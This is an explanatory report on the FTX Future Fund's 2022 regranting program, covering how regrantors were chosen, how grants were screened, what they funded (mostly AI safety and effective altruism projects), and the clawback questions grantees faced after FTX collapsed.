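# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 Regranting Program and Its Regrantors

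## How the program was set up and its regrantors chosen, January to April 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that made grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt. The fund tried out a method called regranting. It assigned budgets to more than 100 outside people, the regrantors, who recommended grants in their spare time, and it approved their recommendations unless a check turned up a problem. Artificial intelligence (AI) received more of these grants, and more of the money, than any other field.

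### The fund and its backers

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of Bahamas-based FTX, supplied most of the money for the company's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. The foundation dates from February 2021, according to an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It started a climate program and a fellowship in the Bahamas before the Future Fund, according to another entry there.

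Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, shaped both the Future Fund's donor, Bankman-Fried, and its staff. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), an article on Michael Lewis's book about Bankman-Fried, says that Will MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT. MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers who had launched the movement the year before, argued that he should make as much money as possible in order to save the most lives, which members of the movement call "earning to give". In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) wrote that Bankman-Fried had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give essentially all of it away.

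By then MacAskill was also on the Future Fund's team. The fund's launch post lists him with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the chief executive, Nick Beckstead. It also lists three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, as major donors. Beckstead had long made grants at Open Philanthropy, the other large funder in effective altruism. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes Aschenbrenner as "a driving force behind this". A fifth member, Avital Balwit, had joined by the end of June.

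These four planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and thought they could give away as much as $1 billion. Four people could not look closely at so many projects on their own, which explains much of the regranting program's design.

### The case for regranting

In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the public announcement of 28 February, Aschenbrenner and Beckstead (2022) argued mainly that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities. Someone who works in a field, or who knows a particular circle of students and researchers, may notice a promising person long before that person thinks of applying to a foundation. The program would give such people money to act on what they knew. Aschenbrenner and Beckstead hoped it would find grants the staff would have missed, help new people start projects, and reveal who had a talent for grantmaking.

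The fund wanted regrantors to seed new projects, bring in new people and try approaches that had received little attention. It warned that it was less likely to approve money for organizations that effective altruist funders already supported. It suggested that a regrantor might choose a tractable problem in their own field and announce a big prize for solving it.

MacAskill also argued that when a few donors hold most of the money in a movement, people have an incentive to believe whatever will get them funded. He wrote that spreading out the decisions was a major motive for the program, since a person with an unorthodox idea could now find support from several people with different views and contacts. This argument is weaker than the one about local knowledge. The regrantors brought a wider range of judgment to choosing projects, but the money still came mainly from one man's fortune, and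 one small staff could still turn any proposal down. A stranger with an unorthodox idea also could not easily approach a regrantor, because the fund had decided not to publish the regrantors' names.

The fund presented the program as an experiment. The fund's main aim for 2022 was to test ways of giving that could grow very large. It ran regranting alongside an open call, a public application round that received over 1,700 proposals in three weeks.

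### Choosing the regrantors

In May, Beckstead (2022) wrote in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* that the staff had designed the core of the program in early January. They spent much of the next three months talking to people the program might affect and changing it to reduce the risks. A trial group started in late February, and the public announcement followed on February 28, the day the open call began. In early April the program expanded to full size, with more than 100 regrantors and a second group of grant recommenders, who had no budget but could suggest grants through a fast-track form. The fund set aside over $100 million for the two groups.

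The fund's own figures differ slightly. The February announcement put the trial group at 21 people, with budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) counted 20 people and put the smallest budgets at $100,000, with more budgets near the bottom of the range than the top. The same update gives the number of grant recommenders as over 50 in one passage and over 60 in another. These differences matter little, though the lower minimum suggests that the fund chose to spread its money over more people than it had first planned.

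The fund's staff invited some people from their existing networks to become regrantors and also took referrals. Anyone else could ask to join by recommending at least one grant through the fund's form and then filling in a short expression of interest. The recommendation gave the staff an actual funding idea to judge along with the candidate's background. There was no fixed deadline. Aschenbrenner told one reader in early March that the fund was assessing candidates as they came in and planned to send further invitations at about the end of the month.

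The announcement asked for expertise in the fund's areas of interest, good judgment about people and projects, varied networks, and the drive to start things. It also favored people who did not already have easy access to funds and those who might learn something valuable from the work. The list was not meant to be a "who's who" of effective altruism, and the staff expected that many of the effective altruists they most admired would get no budget. It is hard to say how far they succeeded in reaching people without easy access to funds, because recruiting through one's own networks tends to favor people who already have connections to funders.

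Beckstead wrote that the staff had also added an element of randomization to make the program fairer and to lower its "expressive stakes", which presumably means that being included or left out would be less of a sign of what the fund thought of a person. According to Beckstead and colleagues, the staff wanted to try several versions of the program and partly randomized who took part in each one. The staff had worried about quarrels over who got in and how large a budget each person received. There were few, which they credited to the randomization and to careful guidance on communication.

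Parker Whitfill, a reader who commented on the June update, suggested that the fund could also use the random draw to study which traits in a grantmaker lead to better grants. Economists often use the random assignment of judges to court cases in a similar way, to estimate what difference a judge's habits make. An outsider would need to know a good deal about the draw to attempt this, but the fund's posts from February to June 2022 describe it only in a phrase or two. They do not explain who was in the pool, how many places were decided by chance, or whether the draw affected the size of budgets. They also omit the number of people who applied through the public form and the breakdown of regrantors by invitation, referral and application. Without those numbers, nobody outside the fund can tell whether the preference for people without money of their own had any real effect on who was chosen.

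### From recommendation to payment

The fund gave each regrantor a budget and some documents with only basic guidance. Regrantors had to come up with their own ideas, handle all communication with the people they wanted to fund, and take responsibility for the quality of their work. They were not employees and could not speak for the fund. Once they had chosen a project, they sent in a recommendation.

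A staff member then screened the proposed grant for red flags. The staff discussed any doubts in dedicated Slack channels, covering legal risks, public relations, interference with other grantmakers' work, and possible harm to the effective altruist community. They also checked that the grant fitted the fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Technical experts reviewed the proposal where relevant. Another staff member had to endorse the grant, and an independent review came before the final sign-off. The fund then arranged the payment without the regrantor's involvement.

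Beckstead described these steps as typical of the fund's grants, except that reviewers of regrants concentrated on avoiding harm and at most suggested improvements. They did not try to decide whether the project was the best use of the money, because the regrantor had already made that judgment. This made the process fast, and the staff usually finished within 72 hours.

The program relied on personal knowledge, which made conflicts of interest awkward. A reader who made grants from a private cryptocurrency fortune asked whether the screening would rule out grants to acquaintances, saying that such a rule would have blocked several of their own most promising grants. Aschenbrenner replied that regrantors could fund people they knew, and that a diverse network was part of what made them effective. They had to disclose any conflict, and the fund might reject a grant if its staff were uncomfortable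 with it.

The fund's favorite example of the process was a $175,000 grant to Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley. A regrantor came across a paper by Leach on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, thought it promising, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy full time. Leach already had an offer from a law firm and had to answer it soon. The regrantor recommended the grant, the fund approved it within 24 hours, and Leach turned down the firm to do research and writing at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

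Beckstead and colleagues had an obvious reason to pick this case, since an open call would probably have missed Leach, who was about to start a different career, and a funder that took two months to decide would have lost him. But his $175,000 grant was also the largest of the more than 30 that regrantors had made by then for training and career changes, some as small as $1,450. In a day, the staff could check for a conflict of interest or a legal obstacle, but they could hardly form an independent view of a young scholar's promise, so on that question they must have relied almost entirely on one person's reading of one paper. The claim that the grant changed Leach's career also comes from the fund, which was choosing a success to report.

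### Pay, top-ups and the six-month limit

The Future Fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grantmaking. Part of their pay depended on whether the fund later supported the projects they had seeded. The fund did not publish its rates. Beckstead listed an adjusted pay structure among the changes that staff made between January and April to reduce the risk of harm, but he did not say what they had adjusted.

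Paying for volume gives a grantmaker a reason to spend, and two other rules also encouraged spending. Each budget expired after six months, so regrantors lost any money they had not used by about the start of October. The fund also gave more money to regrantors when it wanted to see more of what they were doing, so active regrantors could earn larger budgets than cautious ones. The payment for projects that won later support was the main incentive to be selective, because it rewarded regrantors for finding work that still looked good to the staff some months afterwards. But it also gave them a reason to guess what the staff would like, which conflicts with the hope of bringing in independent views.

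Most regrantors seem to have felt little pressure to spend, since more than half had made no grants by mid-June. They were part-time grantmakers with other work to do, and it takes time to find a good project and persuade someone to take it on. The incentives probably mattered most for the few very active regrantors who used up their budgets and received more.

### The worry about fast spending, and Beckstead's reply

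The program reached full size just as many effective altruists were becoming uneasy about money. On 12 April, George Rosenfeld brought together most of their concerns in an essay, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*. Rosenfeld (2022) thought the new spending was probably good overall but saw two dangers in it. Free dinners, flights and retreats for students looked wasteful and self-serving to outsiders and to some committed members. They also gave students a financial incentive to agree with the movement's ideas rather than question them. If this distorted many people's judgment, the movement would come to depend on the judgment of a few grantmakers.

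Rosenfeld was writing mainly about student groups and events and did not discuss regranting, but one of the essay's points applies directly to it. When many people can each act alone, a bad project may go ahead because the most optimistic of them supports it, even if nearly everyone else would have refused. Effective altruists call this the unilateralist's curse, and a program that gives budgets to 100 people seems likely to cause it.

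Beckstead replied on 10 May that some people seemed to think the fund approved grants in a spirit of "YOLO #sendit". To show that it did not, he pointed to the months of preparation, the trial group, the written guidance and the screening of every grant. He added that the fund was not the main source of money for most of the community spending that people were complaining about. He accepted that worries about speed and oversight were reasonable, and he blamed part of the confusion on the fund itself, which had advertised its ambition and quick decisions but had so far explained little about its safeguards.

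This is a fairly good answer to the unilateralist's curse. No regrantor could pay out money alone, and a staff member who saw all the proposals could spot a project that other funders had turned down for good reason. MacAskill, writing on the same day, warned of the opposite failure, in which everyone holds a veto and the most pessimistic person decides. The regranting program lay between the two because many people could propose grants but only one office could refuse them.

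The reply is weaker on the quality of the grants. Screening for harm will stop a proposal that is illegal, embarrassing or dangerous, and it will catch a conflict of interest if the regrantor discloses it. An undisclosed conflict may well get through, and so may a harmless project that achieves nothing. Beckstead told a reader that the staff made rough estimates of costs and benefits for only a minority of decisions, mostly when they disagreed among themselves about a large grant or a whole area. In June the staff estimated that about 80 percent of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make even without much deference to the regrantor. Whether deference improved the other 20 percent depends on whether the regrantors knew better than the staff. The staff also reported that the screening had stopped a few harmful or inappropriate proposals, and that their caution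 may also have stopped some good ones. The fund made these assessments of its own work a few months into the program, when most of the projects had barely begun.

Peter Wildeford commented on Beckstead's post that people would struggle to criticize the fund's grants while so many of them remained undisclosed. Bankman-Fried agreed, but said this left him a bit confused about where the complaints were coming from. The fund published lists of grants and regrants around the time of its June update.

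The staff's screening could not have caught a problem with the source of the money, because every check Beckstead described concerned the project, the recipient or the regrantor. MacAskill mentioned that the movement's funds could shrink a great deal if FTX crashed, but he treated this as a question of how much there would be to give. On 13 May, Wildeford asked whether it had been a mistake to put "FTX" so prominently in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could harm effective altruism. Six months later, as FTX was collapsing, he commented under the same post that his question had gone unanswered.

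## What regrantors funded, April to October 2022

By the middle of June 2022, a little under halfway through the six-month trial, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million, out of the $100 million or more that the fund had set aside. Beckstead and colleagues broke the regrants down by area and size.

| Regrants by mid-June 2022 | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| **By area** | | |
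| Artificial intelligence | 60 | $11M |
| Effective altruism | 41 | $7M |
| Economic growth | 5 | $5M |
| Epistemic institutions (such as forecasting) | 12 | $4M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 10 | $3M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 | $1M |
| Values and reflective processes | 7 | $1M |
| Four other areas | 22 | under $1M each |
| **By size** | | |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23M |
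| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7M |
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2M |

The average regrant was about $185,000, but few were close to that size. Nearly two thirds were under $50,000, and these averaged roughly $18,000. The 11 largest made up almost three quarters of the money. One grant of $5 million, to a research lab called Ought, accounted for about a sixth of everything the regrantors gave and nearly half of what they gave to AI.

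Regrantors also favored AI much more than the rest of the fund did. About 35 percent of their money went to AI, compared with roughly a fifth in the open call and 7 percent in staff-led grants. Across all three programs, the fund gave more to effective altruism ($34 million) and biorisk ($30 million) than to AI ($20 million). Regrantors may have favored AI partly because they knew more people in the field. It also had many students and independent researchers who could use a few thousand dollars, whereas the staff's largest biorisk investment, $10 million for vaccine trials at the company HelixNano, far exceeded most regrantors' budgets.

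### The AI grants and their results

Ought used its $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. The safety argument for the grant was that if people can check the steps by which an AI system reaches an answer, they may be able to oversee it even when they cannot judge the answer itself. Ought hoped to build systems whose steps people could check.

Other funders already knew Ought well. According to its EA Forum entry, by July 2022 it had also received over $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly $800,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* describes a plan to start with conceptual research and prototypes for automating deliberation, then move toward applications if the results justified it. The regrant was larger than the other three funders' support combined,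 so it may well have changed what Ought could do. But the program's largest grant did not require a regrantor to discover someone unknown, and it went to the kind of organization the fund had said it was less likely to support through regranting.

Elicit outlasted the Future Fund. In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Ought sold the new company its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept a stake in it. Three board members with no financial interest in the company, Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided to make the sale, using an independent valuation. Elicit then announced $9 million in seed funding. The regrant therefore helped pay for a product that investors thought worth backing. The investment is weaker evidence that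 the regrant made AI safer, because a good research assistant can succeed commercially even if its methods don't help people supervise more powerful systems.

The ML Safety Scholars program, which received up to $490,000, aimed to train new researchers. It offered undergraduates a paid summer course in machine learning, deep learning and the safety of both (TW123, Dan H and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*). Much of the teaching material came from public courses at universities such as MIT and Michigan.

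Thomas Woodside, the program's manager, reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* on 1 November that 63 students had graduated and 41 had dropped out. If the program spent the whole grant, it cost about $7,800 per graduate. Many who left had not believed the organizers' warning that the course would take 30 to 40 hours a week. Eight had plagiarized, and at least two students seemed to have enrolled only for the stipend, intending to copy every assignment.

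The graduates were mostly enthusiastic. In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and only one said it had made them think it was less important. Most said they would not have taken part without the stipend. This is the best evidence that the money made a difference, since anyone could study the same material online for free. But the survey did not include students who had dropped out. About 90 percent of the graduates had had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety before they applied, so the course mostly helped people who were already interested go further. Woodside wrote that the real test would be what the graduates went on to do, and planned to ask them in the spring.

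Other AI regrants funded a survey, prizes and policy work. AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a much-cited 2016 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Another $50,000 funded prizes for the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. A trojan is a hidden behavior that a neural network shows only under particular conditions, and contestants had to work out which networks contained one without knowing those conditions. A further $30,000 went to prizes for papers on adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years to work on AI policy and high-skilled immigration.

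The most common regrants were much smaller grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety. Regrantors made more than 20 of these. They also supported individual researchers, with $42,600 for Andi Peng's salary and computing costs, and $37,500 for Thomas Kwa.

Some of these people could probably have found the money elsewhere. The Long-Term Future Fund, a separate and older fund, paid out 327 grants averaging about $37,000 between January 2022 and April 2023. Linchuan Zhang, one of its grantmakers, commented under the June update that the fund was keen to hear from people who wanted to train in AI safety, and that it could assess them better than many individual regrantors. But it rejected more than half of its applicants and took a median of 29 days to reply, whereas the Future Fund usually approved a regrant within three days. The faster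 answer may have mattered a good deal to a student making summer plans.

### Grants outside AI

Regrantors' choices outside AI were more varied. One of the largest grants, $2 million, launched the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, whose forecasters would predict trends in public data from the website Our World in Data and explain their reasoning. The centre continued to operate after the Future Fund ended. Open Philanthropy lists a later project with it on alternatives to animal products, and Longterm Wiki's *Swift Centre — Alternative Protein Forecasting* puts the value of that contract at $116,707, a figure last updated in June 2025. The Future Fund's open call had also funded Good Judgment, an established forecasting company, to make forecasts using Our World in Data. The fund may have wanted two groups to try it, but the overlap shows that regrantors did not always find work that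 the other programs would have missed.

Another regrant provided $150,000 to help Moncef Slaoui write a memoir, particularly about directing Operation Warp Speed, the American government's program to develop Covid-19 vaccines quickly. A conventional application round for longtermist projects probably wouldn't have attracted this proposal, though a first-hand account of how a government sped up vaccine development could be useful in another pandemic. Regrantors also put $100,000 into prizes for essays criticizing effective altruism.

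Elizabeth, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, describes her experience as a recipient in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*. In the summer of 2022 she received two grants, totaling $33,000, to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers. She spent some of the money on her own salary and some on researchers she was trying out. When the project ended with money left over, her regrantor let her use the rest for anything reasonable. This trust suited a freelancer with many ideas, but it would also have made the grant hard to judge against its original purpose. FTX told her she did not need to pay tax on the money. She later called this the clearest sign she had received that something was wrong with the foundation, and regretted attributing it to the usual disorder of effective altruist organizations.

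### Was regranting the best of the three programs?

In June the staff said they were more excited about regranting than about any other method they had tried. The open call had produced 69 grants worth about $26 million, an average of roughly $380,000, but it had taken about twice as much time as they had hoped and attracted fewer new founders. Staff-led grantmaking had accounted for by far the most money, about $73 million in 25 grants. The staff thought these grants were good, but they had expected other funders to support most of the best ones anyway, and they doubted that staff-led grantmaking could grow very large.

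The Future Fund had three main pieces of evidence for regranting. Most of the regrants seemed to be opportunities it would not otherwise have known about. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The fund also estimated that it would probably have made about 80 percent of the grants by value anyway.

The claim that most regrants were new to the staff is in tension with the claim that the staff would have approved most of the money themselves. If both are true of the same grants, regrantors were valuable mainly because they found good projects that the staff didn't know about but would have funded. The fund would then have gained little from its promise to defer to regrantors' judgment, and could perhaps have done as well by paying people for tips.

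But the two claims may describe different grants, because the staff counted new opportunities by number and their own agreement by value. The 11 largest regrants made up about 74 percent of the money. If the staff would have made all of those, they needed to agree with only about $2 million of the remaining $8 million or so to reach 80 percent. They could have doubted all of the 110 smallest grants without changing the result much, and those grants could also include most of the new opportunities. On this reading, regrantors found many unfamiliar students and researchers but sent most of the money to projects the staff would have liked anyway. The Ought grant fits this pattern. Manifold Markets, a prediction market company that received $1 million through regranting, was also on the staff's list of interesting proposals from the open call.

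The fund had some evidence that scouting alone was not enough. It had let the public recommend grants through an online form, but closed the form after finding the suggestions less useful than it had hoped. Regrantors did better, which could be because the staff had chosen them, paid them or given them budgets. The grant recommenders, who had no budgets, were a closer comparison, especially as chance had partly decided who got which role. If recommenders had found equally good projects, the budgets would have been unnecessary, but Beckstead and colleagues did not report the two groups' results separately.

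The average regrant was about half the size of the average open-call grant, so each one must have taken less than a quarter as much staff time. Most of the difference came from the large number of applications to the open call, of which the fund accepted 4 percent. Regrantors searched for grants themselves and never sent the staff most of the ideas they rejected. The staff expected to save even more time later, since much of the work so far had gone into designing the program.

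Dominik Peters, a reader, asked whether the fund's estimates of value for time included the time that regrantors spent. The staff did not answer under the post. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be difficult either way, because an open call takes up more of the applicants' time. Still, the fund paid its regrantors, so it could have reported the cost of at least part of their time. Without that figure, the evidence shows that regranting reduced the work of a very small staff, but not that it reduced the cost of the whole process.

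The open call may also have been an unusually weak comparison for regranting. One commenter, Locke_USA, doubted that someone outside effective altruism with a full-time job could come up with a fundable project in three weeks. Another, Minh Nguyen, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after applications had closed. Regrantors had six months to look for people and could encourage them to apply. A longer, better-publicized open call might have attracted more of the founders the staff hoped for.

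More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, so the results reflect the choices of a minority. The fund could reasonably regard the others' inactivity as harmless, because it kept the unspent money. But their inactivity makes it hard to say how well the method would work on a larger scale. Adding another 100 people might produce a few more active grantmakers and many more unused budgets, and the staff had not explained how they would tell in advance which people would make grants.

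Beckstead and colleagues thought the founders of new projects looked impressive, but had seen too little of the founders' work to know whether it would go well. They planned to estimate the cost-effectiveness of the fund's grants more thoroughly later in the year.

Parker Whitfill proposed a more rigorous way to do this. Besides using the random element in the choice of regrantors, the fund could score projects and later compare those that narrowly qualified for funding with those that narrowly missed it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Projects near the cutoff should be similar in most respects, so any later difference between them is probably due to the funding. The fund could also approve some borderline grants at random. Either method would require the fund to assess both funded and rejected projects a few years later.

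These ideas would have been hard to apply to the grants the fund had already made. The first reviewers of the open call scored applications, but the fund accepted only 18 percent of those that scored six or more out of ten, so that score was not a clear cutoff. Regrantors also differed from judges in finding their own cases, so a regrantor with better results might simply have known better people. The fund could still have used the random draw to study a broader question, by following the people who narrowly missed getting a budget and checking whether fewer new projects started among their contacts.

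### After June

Regranting continued through the summer, but much less is public about this period. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short news item on the fund's website figures, says that regrantors had promised over $50 million by 1 September, about $20 million more than in mid-June. The total was roughly half of the money set aside, with a month of the trial left.

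ChainCatcher reached its total of $210 million by adding $50 million in regrants to over $160 million committed by the fund's staff. It may have counted the regrants twice. As of June, the fund had made $132 million in grants of all kinds, including regrants, and expected to make about $25 million more soon. Those figures add up to $157 million, close enough to $160 million to suggest that the $160 million already included regrants. Double counting would not affect the $50 million figure for regrants. Manifund, a later regranting platform, wrote in 2023 that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million over the program's six months, but this looks like the amount set aside rather than the amount given out.

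The fund's public lists left out some grants. In November, Deogin (2022) wrote in *Some important questions for the EA Leadership* that the fund had paid for a project on solar geoengineering and global catastrophic risk but had refused to list it on its website. Deogin did not say whether a regrantor had recommended the project. Oliver Habryka, who had worked on grants at Effective Altruism Funds, replied that roughly a fifth of the funding there was also private, mostly because individual recipients wanted privacy. The Future Fund may have had similar reasons, but because of the omissions, outsiders cannot check its totals or judge the full range of its grants.

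The staff guessed in June that the program should probably continue in some form, and had promised to review it and the quality of its grants more systematically in October. That review does not seem to have been published. Manifund had good reason to cite the most thorough evaluation available when it launched its own program the following year, but it mentioned only "a 2022 retro" in which the fund had called regranting promising. The staff may have started the review privately, but they had only a few weeks between the end of the trial and the collapse of FTX.

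## The collapse of FTX and the attempts to recover grants, from November 2022

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, depended heavily on FTT, a token FTX had created. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, traces the exchange's troubles to this report. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues had let Alameda use customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

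The Future Fund's five staff members resigned on Thursday, 10 November. In a joint statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded them. They expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its promises, and offered to answer grantees' questions as private individuals. On Friday FTX, Alameda and the rest of the group, 134 companies in all, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware.

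Readers of the statement argued about whether anyone should have foreseen the collapse. Employees who had left Alameda in 2018 described bad trades and careless handling of money. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, wrote that almost everyone he had asked told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied more than most people. None of them had expected large-scale fraud. Lightcone had taken the Future Fund's money anyway, partly because Habryka thought this would leave more of the other funders' money for other projects. Some people close to the fund therefore distrusted Bankman-Fried, but the regranting program's checks gave them no opportunity to say so.

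### Grantees without their money

Those affected included at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's (2023) summary of a Reuters investigation. Some never received the money the fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to. The summary does not separate regrants from the fund's other grants.

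Elizabeth, the blogger with two grants totaling $33,000, is a documented regrant recipient. She had spent about 80 percent of the money when FTX collapsed, and she could drop the project at once because she was a freelancer with savings and other clients. A woman she knew had a much harder time. The woman had quit her job and moved to another country, believing that FTX's money would always be there, and then had to pay to move home and start again. Elizabeth does not say whether the woman's grant came through a regrantor.

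Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the EA Forum as Molly, explained in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that a binding agreement might make an unpaid grantee an unsecured creditor, meaning one with a claim to the money but no collateral. She warned that there might be nothing left for such creditors. Someone who had only a regrantor's encouragement, and no agreement with the fund, presumably had no claim.

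Open Philanthropy had paused most of its longtermist funding, but it said in *Some comments on recent FTX related events* that it would still consider urgent requests, including those from FTX's grantees. It then opened a short application form, described in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, for people who had not received their money and for people who wanted to set money aside to return to FTX's creditors. Applicants could attach the proposal they had sent to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy expected to turn down some applicants, possibly a sizeable fraction, because its standard for longtermist grants was rising.

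It also did not expect to insure grantees against having to repay FTX. One reader had suggested that such a guarantee might be cheap and would spare many people much worry. Another replied that it could backfire, since the estate would have more reason to sue grantees if a wealthy funder had agreed to cover their repayments. Open Philanthropy eventually gave $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees through career transitions. This total excludes grants to organizations and other recipients, which Open Philanthropy listed separately.

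### What the law allowed the estate to reclaim

Grantees who had received their money now worried about losing it. Bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company's estate recover some of the payments the company made before it failed and share the money among its creditors. This is called a clawback, and the FTX estate had two main ways to attempt one.

A preference claim covers payments made in the 90 days before the filing, here from about mid-August 2022. The rule stops a company that is about to fail from paying a favored creditor ahead of the others. It does not fit gifts well, because the recipient of a donation is not usually a creditor. But a grantee with a signed agreement for a later installment might have been a creditor, and Molly expected the estate's lawyers to ask for recent grants back.

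A fraudulent transfer claim goes back two years under federal law, and some state laws go back further. The estate can win by proving that the company made the payment with intent to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also win without proving intent if the company was insolvent, or the payment made it insolvent, and it did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. The recipient may be innocent in either case.

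A grantee's legal position also depended on which entity had paid it. Many grants came from the FTX Foundation's nonprofit corporation, later renamed FTX Philanthropy, which was not among the 134 bankrupt companies. Other grantees had received money directly from Alameda or another bankrupt company. If the foundation counted as the first recipient of FTX's money, its grantees were later recipients. The estate can pursue later recipients too, but they have a good defense if they gave something of value for the money, in good faith and without knowing that the original payment could be undone. This defense protects a charity's landlord or employees, who supplied a building or their labor, but it was much less clear whether it protected the charity itself.

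### A $40,000 regrant already spent on salary

Suppose a regrantor recommended a $40,000 grant to an independent researcher, the foundation paid it in May 2022, and by November the researcher had spent it all on their salary while doing the agreed work. The payment came about six months before the bankruptcy, so the 90-day rule would not apply, but the two-year rule would. Having spent the money would not in itself be a defense, because the estate could demand an equal sum from the researcher's savings.

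A commenter on Molly's post pointed out that courts look at value from the creditors' side, which weakens the argument that the researcher's six months of work was fair value for $40,000. Creditors can sell a truck that a company bought for $40,000, but not a paper on AI safety. Another commenter suggested that FTX's giving had improved its reputation, which was worth something to a business. The researcher might do better to argue that the foundation was the first recipient and had received the promised work in exchange for its grant.

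The researcher could have been much safer if a small charity had signed the grant agreement, received the same $40,000, and hired them to do the same work for the same pay. The estate could still have pursued the charity, but it would have had almost no hope of recovering wages the researcher had earned as an employee.

In practice, the cost of suing probably protected the researcher better than any of these arguments. The estate's most expensive lawyers charged around $2,000 an hour, so 20 hours of their time would have cost as much as the whole grant.

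In this example, the foundation paid the $40,000 directly to the researcher, so the estate could not recover it from the regrantor, however bad the recommendation had been. The estate could try to recover the regrantor's own fee, though the regrantor could argue that they had earned it by finding and recommending grants. A regrantor whose organization took in money and passed it on would also have been a recipient.

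### Whether to give the money back

In December 2022 FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily. Molly (2022), in *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, advised grantees to see a bankruptcy lawyer first. Anyone who returned money without a written release could face a second demand for it. Waiting would also cost little, since the managers said they would charge interest only from the date they sued. One reader noted that freelancers might owe self-employment tax for 2022 on a grant and get no relief from that tax for repaying the grant the following year.

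The same discussion cited the bankruptcy of Bernard Madoff's investment firm as a guide to how aggressively the FTX estate would seek repayment. Madoff's trustee had dropped or decided not to bring 533 claims because of hardship. He also settled with the charity Hadassah for about 58 percent of the disputed sum, to keep a nonprofit hospital open. But FTX's managers did not have to follow that trustee's example.

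Many grantees also felt that they might owe the money morally even if no court would make them pay. Elizabeth later argued for this view. She reasoned that prosperity depends on trust, which will break down if people may steal for a good enough cause, and that one way to discourage such theft is to keep the stolen money from paying for the projects the thief wanted. But she also thought that people should keep what they had earned, so she believed grantees owed only the part that they had neither spent nor earned. She counted taxes and the cost of moving home as already spent.

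I find this hard to fault for individuals.

A researcher who spent six months on a project had given up other paid work to do it, so repaying the whole grant would leave them worse off than if they had never received it. This argument against repayment is less convincing for a charity that spent the money on its own mission, because the charity got the work it wanted and FTX's customers paid for it.

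After FTX's estate sued in 2024 over Lightcone's grants, Habryka wrote that he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had still had it, but that Lightcone had spent almost all of it on the work it was meant for. He had asked two funders for money to repay FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. He thought that bankruptcy law treated charities unfairly, and that Congress should extend a 1998 law that shields some gifts by individuals so that it also covers corporate donations.

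Another commenter replied that the 1998 law offers no protection when the donor meant to defraud creditors, so extending it would not have helped with money from someone like Bankman-Fried or Madoff. Lightcone had received all its grants within about seven months of 2022. The commenter argued that a rule generous enough to protect those grants would encourage the owners of a failing company to give away its remaining money, since most people would rather support a charity than pay their creditors. The commenter added that the charity had at least got some useful work out of the grants, while the victims had got nothing.

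### What the estate recovered

The estate concentrated on large gifts. In 2024 a court-appointed examiner reported on the investigations into FTX, and Molly highlighted the findings on charities. The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had listed over 1,200 charitable donations by the FTX group and worked down from the largest, while a smaller firm, Landis, helped with the smaller ones. The two firms had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court.

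That is at most about $1.4 million per nonprofit, far more than a typical regrant. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in. They did not give a cutoff, and Molly knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demand letters. About two thirds of the regrants made by mid-June 2022 were below that size. A letter costs almost nothing to send, so a small grantee who received one could infer little about whether the estate would sue. Elizabeth received a single email, thought it might be a scam, and heard nothing more.

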